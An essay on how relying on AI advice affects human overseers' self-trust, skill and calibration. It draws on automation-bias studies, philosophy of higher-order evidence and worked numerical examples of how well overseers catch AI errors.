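# How relying on AI advice affects the self-trust and skill that human overseers need to catch AI errors

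## What self-trust is and why checking an AI depends on it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person check an AI system's outputs and correct, reject or report the wrong ones. Hospitals, airlines, banks and software firms work this way, and the European Union has written a duty of human oversight into law. All of them assume that the overseer can notice a wrong output and will act on it. Psychologists have asked since the 1980s whether steady reliance on a machine weakens that ability, and philosophers have recently begun asking the same question.

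*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an invented example of a person who is formally in charge but no longer acts on her own beliefs. An experienced radiologist reads chest scans with a system that labels lung nodules (small growths) as benign or suspicious. The system labels one nodule benign, which means the patient can go home without follow-up. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiculated edges (thin spikes that extend into the surrounding tissue), and she knows that the patient has a long history of smoking. Both are well-established warning signs, so she concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. She sends the patient home anyway because she believes the system is a better judge of nodules than she is.

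To catch the error, the overseer must first see the evidence. The spikes have to be on a screen she looks at, and she needs the training to recognize them as spikes. She must then form her own judgment about what they mean, which a reader who starts from the label may never do. She also has to give that judgment enough weight to act on it when it conflicts with the machine's answer, and she needs the time and authority to act. The radiologist saw the spikes and drew the right conclusion, but she still let the error through because she gave her conclusion too little weight.

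An overseer must meet all four requirements to catch an error, so the chances of meeting them multiply. If she meets each one 90% of the time, given that she has met the ones before it, she catches about 66% of errors (0.9⁴). A hospital that only counts missed errors cannot tell which requirements its overseers are failing to meet, and the possible failures have little in common.

A lack of time or authority, for instance, may have nothing to do with the overseer's state of mind. Jovchevski and colleagues mention reports that Israeli military analysts approved targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender after a few seconds each. The authors hold that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the fault lies with whoever used the system that way. They also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant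 is to reoffend. Many didn't think the tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so made their decisions less risky for themselves. Such people may trust their own judgment completely and still follow the tool's advice.

### Accounts of self-trust

Philosophers who write about self-trust mostly start from the problem that nobody can show that their perception, memory and reasoning are reliable without using at least one of them, so any such proof assumes what it is meant to establish. Descartes hoped that a good God would guarantee whatever he found impossible to doubt, but he had to rely on his own reasoning to prove that God exists. Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, concludes that no such guarantee is available, and that people who want anything like a normal life have to trust their faculties without one.

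Elizabeth Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, treats reliance as the core of self-trust. A person relies on her faculties when she uses them to form beliefs in a way that serves her well only if they are reliable. She can do this without having any opinion on whether they are reliable, or even while doubting it. Linda Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, holds that a person trusts herself when she both relies on her faculties and assumes that they are generally reliable. Zagzebski points out that a person can make this assumption without relying on her faculties, because she may rely on something else that she also believes to be reliable.

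Zagzebski meant this as a logical point, and she thought it could not apply to all of a person's faculties at once, since nobody has a substitute for all of them. The overseer's case is narrower, because the radiologist can do without her own reading of nodules if a machine supplies one, and still trust her eyes to read the label. So the self-trust that matters for oversight is trust in a particular ability for a particular kind of task. This trust also escapes Foley's circle, at least partly, because biopsy results and later scans give a radiologist outside evidence of how good her readings are, provided she has made her own readings to compare with them.

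Now suppose the radiologist can still read scans as well as ever, but for a year she has let the system's labels stand. By Zagzebski's definition, she has lost her self-trust in this task without changing her mind about her ability. She has also lost it on Fricker's account, which emphasizes reliance, but there the loss looks easy to reverse, because she would rely on herself again as soon as the system was switched off.

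Other philosophers think self-trust requires more than reliance. In *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, Alessandra Tanesini (2019) adds confidence in one's own willpower and a disposition to feel certain at the right moments. She describes a traveller who clearly remembers putting her passport in her bag and believes her memory is good, but cannot stop checking. Even if the traveller trains herself to leave the bag alone, Tanesini argues, she does not fully trust herself as long as the anxiety remains. Somebody weighing evidence ultimately has to rely on a feeling of ease or doubt to decide when to stop, because she would never finish if she tried to settle that question by always weighing more evidence. An overseer whose doubts no longer bother her will therefore stop looking too early, even if she is good at spotting errors.

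Katherine Dormandy, who edited the volume containing Tanesini's chapter, goes further and argues that self-trust resembles trust in a friend. She points out that Foley and Zagzebski both expect a responsible person to supervise her faculties by reflecting critically and taking care. This fits badly with the idea that self-trust is reliance on the faculties alone. On her account, a person who trusts herself cares about her own need to get things right, holds herself to doing her best to meet it, and has reason to feel let down if she is careless. Someone can rely on herself without any of this, like a child who does the minimum of homework because he has to.

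On Dormandy's account, the radiologist who has let the AI's labels stand for a year still has some self-trust if she regards a missed tumour as her own failure. If she has stopped minding, a rule that makes her write down her own reading before she sees the label will make her rely on her judgment again, but may not restore her trust in it. Dormandy also thinks that self-trust sustains itself. People tend to live up to their picture of themselves, so someone who treats her own judgment as not worth the trouble will take less trouble over it. Her lapse of habit would then become harder to reverse. This prediction is plausible, but Dormandy bases it on how trust works between people and on general psychology, and does not test it on anyone who checks machines.

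Tanesini's chapter traces timid and servile forms of self-mistrust to damaged self-esteem, a fairly stable trait. Some overseers may therefore defer to an AI because they defer to everyone, so evidence that overseers defer to AI is not enough to show that AI caused the deference.

### Confidence, calibration and skill

Most experiments measure self-confidence rather than measuring self-trust directly. They ask participants how likely their answers are to be right. These ratings are easy to collect, but people may read too much into them.

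Confidence is how sure a person says she is, while self-trust, in the sense that matters for oversight, shows in what she does. A doctor who is only 60% sure that a nodule is dangerous acts on her own judgment if she orders a biopsy even though the system has called the nodule benign. A colleague who is 90% sure it is dangerous may still accept the system's label to avoid an argument.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when she reports being 80% sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* compares this to treating oneself as a measuring instrument with a known reliability, which one's confidence ought to match. It gives the example of a witness who saw a murder at close range and is sure that the culprit is number three in the line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses are generally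 overconfident, especially when they were under stress. Her certainty was sincere, but it was a poor guide to how likely she was to be right.

A person can be well calibrated without being skilled. A first-year student who guesses whether each scan in a stack shows cancer, reports 50% confidence every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless as a checker. Skill here means how well a person does the task without the AI. It can fall without the person noticing. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* calls this "autonomy self-deception", in which a user keeps up an illusion of competence while coming to depend on the system.

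A drop in confidence among people who work with AI is therefore ambiguous evidence. They may have become worse at the task, or they may have been overconfident before and are now better calibrated.

### Automation bias

Automation researchers call what the radiologist did automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, even when available evidence contradicts it. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s, described it as using the machine's cues in place of actively seeking and checking information. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong cue, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no cue came. Pilots in a flight simulator made an error of commission when they followed an automated checklist's advice to shut down a healthy engine. A pilot makes an error of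 omission by letting the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because the autopilot gives no alert, even though the altimeter is in plain view.

Automation bias, by definition, requires evidence against the automated advice. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it is unlucky rather than biased. Jovchevski and colleagues require evidence that someone with the expertise proper to the role could recognise as contradictory if she made the effort. Overseers who have lost their skill can still meet this definition. A radiologist who no longer recognises spiculated edges counts as having had the evidence, because her role calls for someone who would recognise them. Her error therefore counts as automation bias, although the underlying problem is her loss of skill.

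The Delft paper divides automation bias into a weak form, in which the person never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine, and a strong form, in which she pays attention to that evidence but follows the machine anyway.

Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system with automated decision support. In the simpler scenarios, students who received incorrect advice made 33.3% more errors of omission and 65.8% more errors of commission than students working without support, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. This failure of attention has little to do with how the students rated their own judgment, because they had not formed a judgment on the matter in question. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey also link complacency about machines to attention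 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), and find that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one.

In a pathology study that illustrates strong bias, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert followed an AI recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved the answer in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, the expert gave up a correct evaluation for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts had looked at the samples and reached a judgment, often a correct one, so inattention cannot explain the result. They had the skill but did not act on it, which is the gap Zagzebski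 describes between assuming that one is reliable and relying on oneself.

The experts may have been sensible to switch. The experiment did not control for confidence, and a pathologist who is unsure of her estimate and knows that the system is usually right has a good reason to follow it. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a machine is excessive when it goes beyond what the machine's reliability warrants, however confident the user is in herself. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy, though he rates his confidence at only two out of four. The AI system scores the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few gig workers, but he follows it anyway because it has generally served him well. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to discount the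 system's score in this case.

The loan officer is a better example than the pathologists. Anyone who defers to a good adviser will sometimes swap a right answer for a wrong one, so the experts' 38 bad reversals do not by themselves prove that their policy was unreasonable, even though they outnumbered the 29 good ones. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues provides firmer evidence. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate when they received no advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. Strong bias is therefore a failure of self-trust, in that people do not act on a judgment they have made. Whether it is also a mistake depends on how good the adviser is, and Zagzebski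 herself holds that a careful person should sometimes let an authority's belief replace her own reasons.

Two experiments by Linda Skitka and her colleagues suggest that which failure occurs depends on the circumstances. In one, participants could easily get all the relevant data, and their belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they would follow a recommendation that the data contradicted. In the other, checking took effort, and the same belief predicted very little; vigilance mattered more. When an overseer misses an error at work, the two failures look the same from outside, so to tell them apart a researcher has to record what the overseer looked at and what she thought before she saw the machine's answer. Few studies do this, and Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who commit such errors give the contrary information too little weight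 or barely take it in.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Weak and strong automation bias both describe a person who could have caught the error. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to expect people to lose that ability over time. The paper dealt with industrial plants whose operators had handed the controls to a machine. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, but leave operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. According to Bainbridge, the операtor's remaining job is mostly to monitor whether the system is working properly and, if it is not, to call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires cognitive skill.

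Operators used to maintain their skill and self-trust by doing work that the machine now does. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's observation that "physical skills deteriorate when they are not used". As automation improves, the operator has to step in less often and has had less practice when she does. Monitoring also takes skill, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that supervisors without it would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

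Two kinds of loss follow from this argument. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire the skill because the machine did the work that would have taught it. A radiologist who trained before the system arrived can only be deskilled. Her successor, who has only read labeled scans, never acquired the skill, so there is no earlier performance to measure the damage against.

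Bainbridge's argument is strongest for the skills she had in mind. Steadying a chemical process by hand depends on fine timing, which plausibly fades without practice. Recognising a tumour or a flaw in a computer program is a different skill, and an overseer who reviews the machine's outputs every day still gets some kind of practice. Jovchevski and colleagues still expect a loss. They argue that people who always have the system's guidance in front of them get fewer chances to weigh evidence and detect errors, and may come to doubt that they can form and defend a judgment without it. If an organisation also demands a written justification for every departure from the system's recommendation, disagreeing takes more effort just as people are becoming less confident about doing it. They present this as a likely mechanism but do not measure it. It has to be settled case by case whether people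 who regularly rely on AI advice lose the ability to see its errors, or keep the ability but stop acting on it.

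## The pilot who doubts her own reasoning: when it is reasonable to defer

It is sometimes reasonable for an overseer to defer to a machine over her own judgment. People often defer to pharmacists and structural engineers, and we don't think they lack self-trust. To tell when deference is reasonable, we need to know when a person has good reason to doubt her own thinking. Philosophers have debated this largely through a story about a pilot.

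In *Lucky to Be Rational*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a pilot who does some tricky calculations and becomes confident that her plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment. People with hypoxia usually feel clear-headed, even cheerful, and pilots have crashed while confidently making terrible decisions. Elga holds that once the pilot notices her altitude, she should become much less confident in her calculations.

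In Schoenfield's (2018) version of the case, from *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha has instrument readings that support 99% confidence that she has enough fuel, and she correctly concludes that she does. She also knows that pilots reasoning this way at her altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time. "Calibrationists" think she should now be 50% confident, while "steadfasters" think she should stay at 99%.

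The altitude is higher-order evidence, or evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is. Fuel streaming from the wing would be ordinary evidence, because it bears on the fuel itself and anyone who saw it should take it into account. The altitude gives only the pilot a reason for doubt. A colleague on the ground with the same readings could do the same calculation and remain confident.

### Arguments for and against losing confidence

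Most people initially think Aisha would be reckless to fly out over the Pacific, especially with passengers on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reports that some philosophers take this as a sign that something is wrong with both the action and the belief behind it.

In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen describes a pilot, Amelia, who is at 11,000 feet with the fuel formula written down in front of her. He concludes that when she judges how reliable her thinking is, she must not rely on the reasoning in doubt, a requirement philosophers call Independence. Otherwise she could argue that the formula shows she has enough fuel, that this is the answer she got, and that hypoxia therefore hasn't affected her this time. A pilot who had botched the calculation could say the same thing with the same conviction. Sophie Horowitz has pointed out that,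 without Independence, a pilot who often flew at that height could also count each of her conclusions as a success, build up a perfect record and decide that she was immune to hypoxia.

Steadfasters reply that the state of Aisha's brain has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and that the readings support her conclusion as strongly as they did before she looked at the altimeter. Christensen, who thinks the pilot should lose confidence, admits that doing so creates a problem. In his second example, Amelia reads a friend's note with two facts about when some acquaintances were born. She works out that they entail a third fact, and then notices her altitude. This gives her reason to doubt her logic, but not the note. If she becomes less sure of the conclusion while staying sure of the facts that entail it, she breaks the laws of probability, under which a conclusion can't be less likely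 than the premises that entail it. Christensen accepts that she will violate some requirement of rationality whatever she believes, but he still thinks that losing confidence is the better option.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects to any rule for giving way to self-doubt. A pilot has to use her own reasoning to apply such a rule, and she could get evidence against that reasoning too. A further rule for those cases would be open to the same doubt. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why, if some rule has to be immune to this doubt, it shouldn't be the rule that one should believe what one's evidence supports.

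Another objection is that deferring in this way is unfair to people who reason well. Suppose Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, Anton by reasoning well and Ana by reasoning badly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If each simply adopts 60% confidence in their own conclusion, Ana seems as rational as Anton. Christensen answers this sort of objection by saying that we can still fault Ana for her earlier mistake.

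One attempted compromise lets the pilot stay confident about the fuel while believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt, she would then have to suppose that she had reached a true belief by luck, and if hypoxia was what kept her from revising it, she would even have to be glad of the hypoxia.

Schoenfield better explains why both sides seem right. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs half an hour late should plan to leave at 10. The best plan for her to make therefore differs from the best plan to carry out, which is to leave at 10:30. The same distinction applies to Aisha. Suppose a pilot's penalty is the square of the gap between her confidence in a claim and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. At 50% confidence, the penalty is always 0.25. If pilots could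 be certain of following their evidence correctly, 99% confidence would give an average penalty of about 0.01. But at this altitude half of them reach the wrong conclusion, so if they all plan to be 99% confident in whatever the readings support, half end up nearly certain of something false and the average penalty rises to about 0.49.

Horowitz objects that judging plans by their results might make "have a sandwich before reasoning" a rule of rational belief. That may be a problem for a theory of rationality, but a hospital choosing how its radiologists should work has every reason to care about results, because it has to choose a plan for people who will sometimes carry it out badly. For oversight, the calibrationists' argument is therefore stronger. Their advice still has a drawback, because following it led Aisha to give up confidence in a correct answer.

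### How much to doubt, and when to stop

Sherrilyn Roush has worked out how far a person's confidence should fall. According to Roush, in *Second Guessing*, people should treat their own opinions as they would treat somebody else's. If Alice is 90% sure of something, and you know that she is right only half the time when she is that sure, her opinion should leave you 50% confident. You should correct yourself in the same way. In symbols, where P is your confidence and PR is the objective probability, the rule is:

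P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

In words, if you are confident in a claim to degree x, and you believe that claims you hold with that confidence are true with probability y, your confidence should become y. Roush derives this from a widely accepted principle that your confidence in a claim should match what you take its objective chance to be. The correction can raise confidence as well as lower it, so a radiologist who learns that she is usually underconfident should become more confident.

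A real pilot would rarely know a figure as exact as Aisha's. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, therefore considers a pilot who supposes only that half the people at her altitude get hypoxia. She began 99% confident. There is a 50% chance that her reasoning was sound, in which case that figure stands. If it was unsound, she has no idea how far off she was or in which direction, so the best she can do for that possibility is 50%. Her new confidence is the weighted average:

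0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

This is higher than the calibrationists' 50% for Aisha because Aisha knows that half of all conclusions at her altitude are wrong, whereas Roush's pilot knows only that half of the reasoners are impaired, and an impaired reasoner may still get the right answer. If Roush's pilot thought the chance of impairment was 70%, her confidence would fall to about 65%. If she had started at 70% confidence, a 50% chance of impairment would have lowered it only to 60%.

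Some disagreements should hardly change a person's mind. Two friends split the bill at an ordinary restaurant, and one of them, who is normally good at arithmetic, says they owe $500 each. Roush's method gives his answer almost no weight, because $500 is extremely improbable no matter who believes it. This doesn't break the Independence requirement, because the other friend can reject the figure using her knowledge of restaurant prices, without relying on her own sum. A pharmacist could likewise reject a recommendation for a hundred times the normal dose, even from a system that is usually better than she is.

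Self-doubt could in principle go on forever. The pilot reached her figure of 74.5% with the same brain she has just begun to doubt, so perhaps she should correct that figure too, and then correct the correction. Roush argues that she should stop when her higher-order evidence runs out, which usually happens very quickly. Suppose a radiologist goes through her old reports and finds that biopsies confirmed 75% of the nodules she had called malignant with 90% confidence. The next time she feels 90% sure, she should lower her confidence to 75%. To doubt the 75%, she would need a record of earlier cases in which she had lowered 90% to 75%. She has only just begun making these corrections, so she has no such record and no reason to correct the figure again.

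Psychologists have found that chronic self-doubters are indecisive and tend to change their minds when they hear other people's opinions, although they are no less intelligent than anyone else. Roush thinks each round of doubt raises a new question, but self-doubters mistake it for the previous one and so don't notice that they have no evidence to answer it.

### When the adviser is better than the overseer

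Now suppose the pilot has plenty of oxygen, but a computer that is right more often than she is does the same calculation and finds that she doesn't have enough fuel. Impairment from the altitude could reduce her confidence to 50%. The computer's disagreement can reduce it well below that, because on a yes-or-no question one of them must be right, and the computer is more reliable. Elga has proposed a rule for such disagreements, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pilot should set aside her working and ask what chance she would have given herself, before considering the question, of being right if she and the computer disagreed.

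Some philosophers go further and say that she should give her own reasons no weight. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski support this view, called preemptionism, with an argument from track records. They argue that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will do best by adopting its answer every time, because giving weight to your own reasons can only move you away from the better source. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, formulates the view for AI systems that reliably outperform people in some field, and then argues against it.

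A preemptionist would have the radiologist disregard both the spikes she saw on the nodule that the system had labelled benign and the patient's history of smoking, as long as the system reads nodules better than she does. The main objection is that an authority may lack some of the reasons that a less expert person has. If the system analysed only the image, it had no information about the smoking. Lange thinks this problem is worse with AI than with human experts, because users who know that a system has an excellent record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Human experts also tend to hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their expertise, while many AI systems give no comparable sign.

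A preemptionist can reply that the track record already includes such cases. Even if the system never receives a patient's history, it may still be right 95% of the time. A radiologist who overrules it because of the history has information the system lacks, but she will still make the results worse if she is wrong in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

The rival position is the total evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey and others defend. On this view an authority's answer is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. Lackey worries about people who grow up trusting bad authorities. If they have let those authorities replace their own reasons, they have nothing left with which to notice that something is wrong. Lange turns the total evidence view into a procedure for using AI. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

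- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

One objection is that someone who reads scans less reliably than the system may also be worse at judging when to overrule it. The total evidence view could then be used to justify trusting oneself whenever one feels strongly. Lange's four conditions partly answer this, because a strong feeling isn't one of them. But they also bring his view closer to preemptionism than it first appears. If the system never received the smoking history, the radiologist has a reason not to defer. The spikes probably don't give her one, because they were in the image that the system analysed. Under Lange's procedure, she should defer on the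 point where her training is most relevant, unless she knows that the system tends to misread spiculated edges.

Lange also argues that his procedure would protect experts' skills, since they have to stay alert to spot the exceptions. He offers no evidence for this, and the procedure doesn't require an expert to read the scan herself first. She could start from the label, decide that none of the four conditions applies, and move on without having practised reading a scan.

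### A worked example

Suppose an AI and an overseer answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 95 right, the overseer gets 80 right, and their errors are independent, so knowing whether one is wrong gives no clue about the other. On average, only the AI is right in 19 cases (0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19), and only the overseer is right in 4 (0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04). They disagree in these 23 cases, and the AI is right in 19 of them, or 83%. When they disagree and the overseer knows nothing else about the case, she should always believe the AI. Elga's rule gives the same result, with a 17% chance that she is right.

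But if she defers every time, she catches none of the AI's five errors, and the hospital gains nothing from having her check. If she reports every disagreement, she flags four of the five but also raises 19 false alarms. She misses the fifth because she makes the same mistake as the AI.

The table gives the results for other levels of accuracy. It uses 1,000 questions to avoid fractions and assumes that the overseer reports every disagreement. Errors are independent except in the last row.

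| AI accuracy | Overseer accuracy | AI errors | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree | Errors flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 50 | 230 | 83% | 40 | 190 |
| 95% | 60% | 50 | 410 | 93% | 30 | 380 |
| 99% | 80% | 10 | 206 | 96% | 8 | 198 |
| 99% | 60% | 10 | 402 | 99% | 6 | 396 |
| 95%, shared mistakes | 80% | 50 | 170 | 94% | 10 | 160 |

When the overseer's errors are independent of the AI's, her detection rate equals her own accuracy. An overseer who is right 80% of the time flags 80% of the AI's errors, whether the AI makes fifty or ten. If the AI makes five errors in 100 questions and her accuracy falls to 60%, she flags three of them instead of four, and her false alarms double from 19 to 38.

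A more accurate AI also means more false alarms for each error the overseer catches. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the overseer 80%, she raises about five false alarms for every error she catches. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she raises about 25. She is as accurate as before, but 96% of her reports are now mistaken, and whoever receives them may well stop reading them.

The last row drops the assumption that the overseer's errors are independent of the AI's. Both may misread the same blurred scans, or the overseer may have learned the work by studying the AI's labels. She is still right 80% of the time overall, but she repeats four out of five of the AI's errors, so she flags only 10 of the 50. The two accuracy figures are the same as in the first row, so nobody could discover this from them. Roush makes a related point about two equally reliable people who give incompatible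 answers. The two answers can't both be probably true, so reliability alone doesn't settle what to believe, and one needs more information about the case. For an overseer and an AI, a crucial piece of that information is how much their mistakes overlap.

So far the overseer has known only her average accuracy, an assumption that favours the preemptionist. Suppose instead that her 80% average combines two kinds of case, split equally. When the answer seems clear to her, she is right 99% of the time, and when it doesn't, she is right 61% of the time. The AI is right 95% of the time in both kinds, and errors are again independent. If she follows her own judgment in the clear cases and the AI in the rest, the final answers are right 97% of the time, compared with 95% if she always defers. The claim that one can only lose by departing from the better source is therefore false when a person can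 tell which of her judgments are reliable.

That condition is hard to meet. If she feels certain in the wrong half of the cases and overrules the AI there, final accuracy falls to 78%. Which of the two views is right depends largely on whether overseers are well calibrated. That has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ between a veteran radiologist and a trainee.

### Reporting a disagreement while believing the AI

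In the first version of the example, the overseer can't identify the four cases in which she is right. She can still be useful by believing the AI and reporting that her own reading differed, just as a technician with two thermometers can write down both readings even though she trusts one more. The overseer has a single opinion, that the nodule is probably benign, and she also records what she saw.

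The record is valuable because others can use it to choose which cases to review. A second reviewer who examines the 23 reported disagreements will see four of the AI's five errors. If he examined 23 cases at random, he could expect to see about one. He has to do nearly six reviews for each error, which is worthwhile if catching an error matters more than the effort of six reviews and he can tell who was right. If the overseer were right only 60% of the time, he would have to examine 41 cases to find three errors, and a random 41 would contain about two. An overseer who was right 50% of the time would add nothing, because the cases she disputed would be no more likely to contain errors than cases chosen at random.

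An honest and well-informed overseer who has to record whether the system's answer is correct will say yes in all 23 cases, because that is what she ought to believe. Her 23 disagreements will be recorded if she has to write down her own reading instead, provided she has made one in each case.

Even if the radiologist believes the AI, she still has to decide what to do about the patient. If her disagreement with the label is like the average one in the example, there is a 17% chance that she is right and the nodule is dangerous. She can reasonably believe that it is benign and still order another scan. Her mistake was to send the patient home as if the nodule were certain to be benign.

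### Scoring the overseer against the AI

Overseers often don't find out who was right. Biopsies are invasive, and many patients never have one, so an overseer may have only the AI's answer to compare with her own. If she treats the AI's answer as correct, she will count every disagreement as her mistake, including the four in which she caught an error.

Her overall score then drops from 80% to 77%, the share of cases in which she and the AI agree. The loss is small, but it falls on the cases that matter most for oversight, the five questions that the AI got wrong. She answered four of them correctly, but her score sheet credits her only with the one she got wrong. She was right in 4 of the 23 disagreements, and the sheet shows 0 of 23. An overseer who believed this record and followed Roush's rule would conclude that her dissent was worthless. She would lose self-trust without getting any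 worse at reading scans. Better overseers lose more points under this method, and one who never made a mistake would score only 95%.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. The overseer in the table's last row, who repeats most of the AI's errors, agrees with it 83% of the time. She scores higher than the independent overseer although she catches a quarter as many errors. An organisation that trained or promoted people on this measure would reward them for learning to repeat the AI's errors.

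The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor with the opposite habit. He has evidence that he is unreliable, but he checks each of his diagnoses against his own confidence in it, finds that he was right every time, and concludes that he is reliable after all. He judges his own reliability, whereas the overseer leaves that judgment to the AI. Both need answers from an independent source, and not only for the cases where overseer and AI disagree. The two are wrong together in 10 cases out of 1,000 in the first row of the table and in 40 in the last row, and those errors will be found only if somebody also checks a sample of the cases on which they agreed.

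## How an AI's confidence changes the user's confidence

Overseers can tell when to overrule an AI only if they are more confident when they are more likely to be right. Working with an AI may disrupt this link, because their self-confidence can change while their skill stays the same.

### Trust set against self-confidence

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray at the University of Illinois studied people running a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. Operators could use automatic controllers or run the plant by hand, and the plant occasionally developed faults. Lee and Moray proposed that operators choose between the two based on how much they trust the automatic controllers compared with how confident they are in their own ability to control the plant. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, similarly write that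 people whose confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the automation will often do without it.

Operators also differ in how much they like automation in general. In a simplified form of the model, an operator leaves the automation on when

T − S + b > 0

where T is her trust in the controller, S is her confidence in herself and b is her standing bias toward automation. Someone who rates her trust at 6 out of 10 and her own ability at 7 will still use the controller if her bias is worth 2 points.

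*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. A statistical model based on operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence over time, together with their individual biases, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the plant's three automatic controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but the figures include the biases, so they don't show how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. The model also fitted a further experiment with different faults. In another of the experiments, operators checked a controller more often when they distrusted it. Trust therefore seems to affect both whether overseers look at the evidence and whether they act on it.

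The model predicts what operators will do equally well when they are wrong about the controller and about themselves. Under the model, an operator may stop taking over from the controller because she has lost confidence in herself, or because she has come to trust the controller more while her self-confidence is unchanged.

People's confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI both affect whether they seek a chatbot's advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and let them request a plan written by ChatGPT. Participants requested one for 81% of the events, and did so more often when they had little confidence in themselves or a lot in the AI. Leah Chong and her colleagues had earlier found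 that whether people accepted an AI's chess moves depended mainly on their self-confidence. Colombatto and colleagues suspect the results differ because a chess move alone gives people too little information to judge the AI.

### Confidence that drifts toward the AI's

Lee and Moray's rule treats trust in the machine and confidence in oneself as separate quantities, but they may not stay separate. When people make decisions together, their confidence levels tend to converge, and they remain closer after each person goes back to working alone. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same happens with an AI that displays its confidence, as some medical and financial systems do.

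The participants were 270 American adults recruited online. They used eight facts about a person, including age, occupation and years of education, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered with a slider that also recorded their confidence, from 51% to 100%. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was well calibrated.

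The AI had one of three roles. As an adviser, it showed its answer, and the participant could then revise hers. As a peer, it competed with her, and the more confident answer became final. As a decision-maker, it alone decided the final answer to every question while she watched. For each role, half of the participants learned immediately after every question whether their own answer was right.

All participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so the AI could affect those ratings only through what participants had seen on earlier questions. Li and colleagues measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%, and compared it with the first-round gap. The table shows how much the gap narrowed, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another.

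| Participants | Working with the AI | Alone again afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without immediate feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With immediate feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

About 70% of the shift remained after the AI was removed. The AI's role made no significant difference, so people who only watched it decide were affected about as much as those it advised. The shift was modest, at 0.42 of a standard deviation. That is roughly two percentage points if the gap varied about as much elsewhere as it did in the adviser role during the second round, when its standard deviation was 5.2 points. Participants had only 40 questions with the AI, and it is unclear whether the effect would grow or level off over months of work.

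The AI may not have caused all of this change. Most participants began less confident than the AI, so anything that raised their confidence, including practice, would have moved them toward its level. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that some people who began above the AI's level came down. However, those people might have come down anyway, because people who give unusually high ratings the first time tend to give more ordinary ones the next. The experiment had no group that worked without an AI for all three rounds, or with one that displayed 60% confidence, and either would have been a better test.

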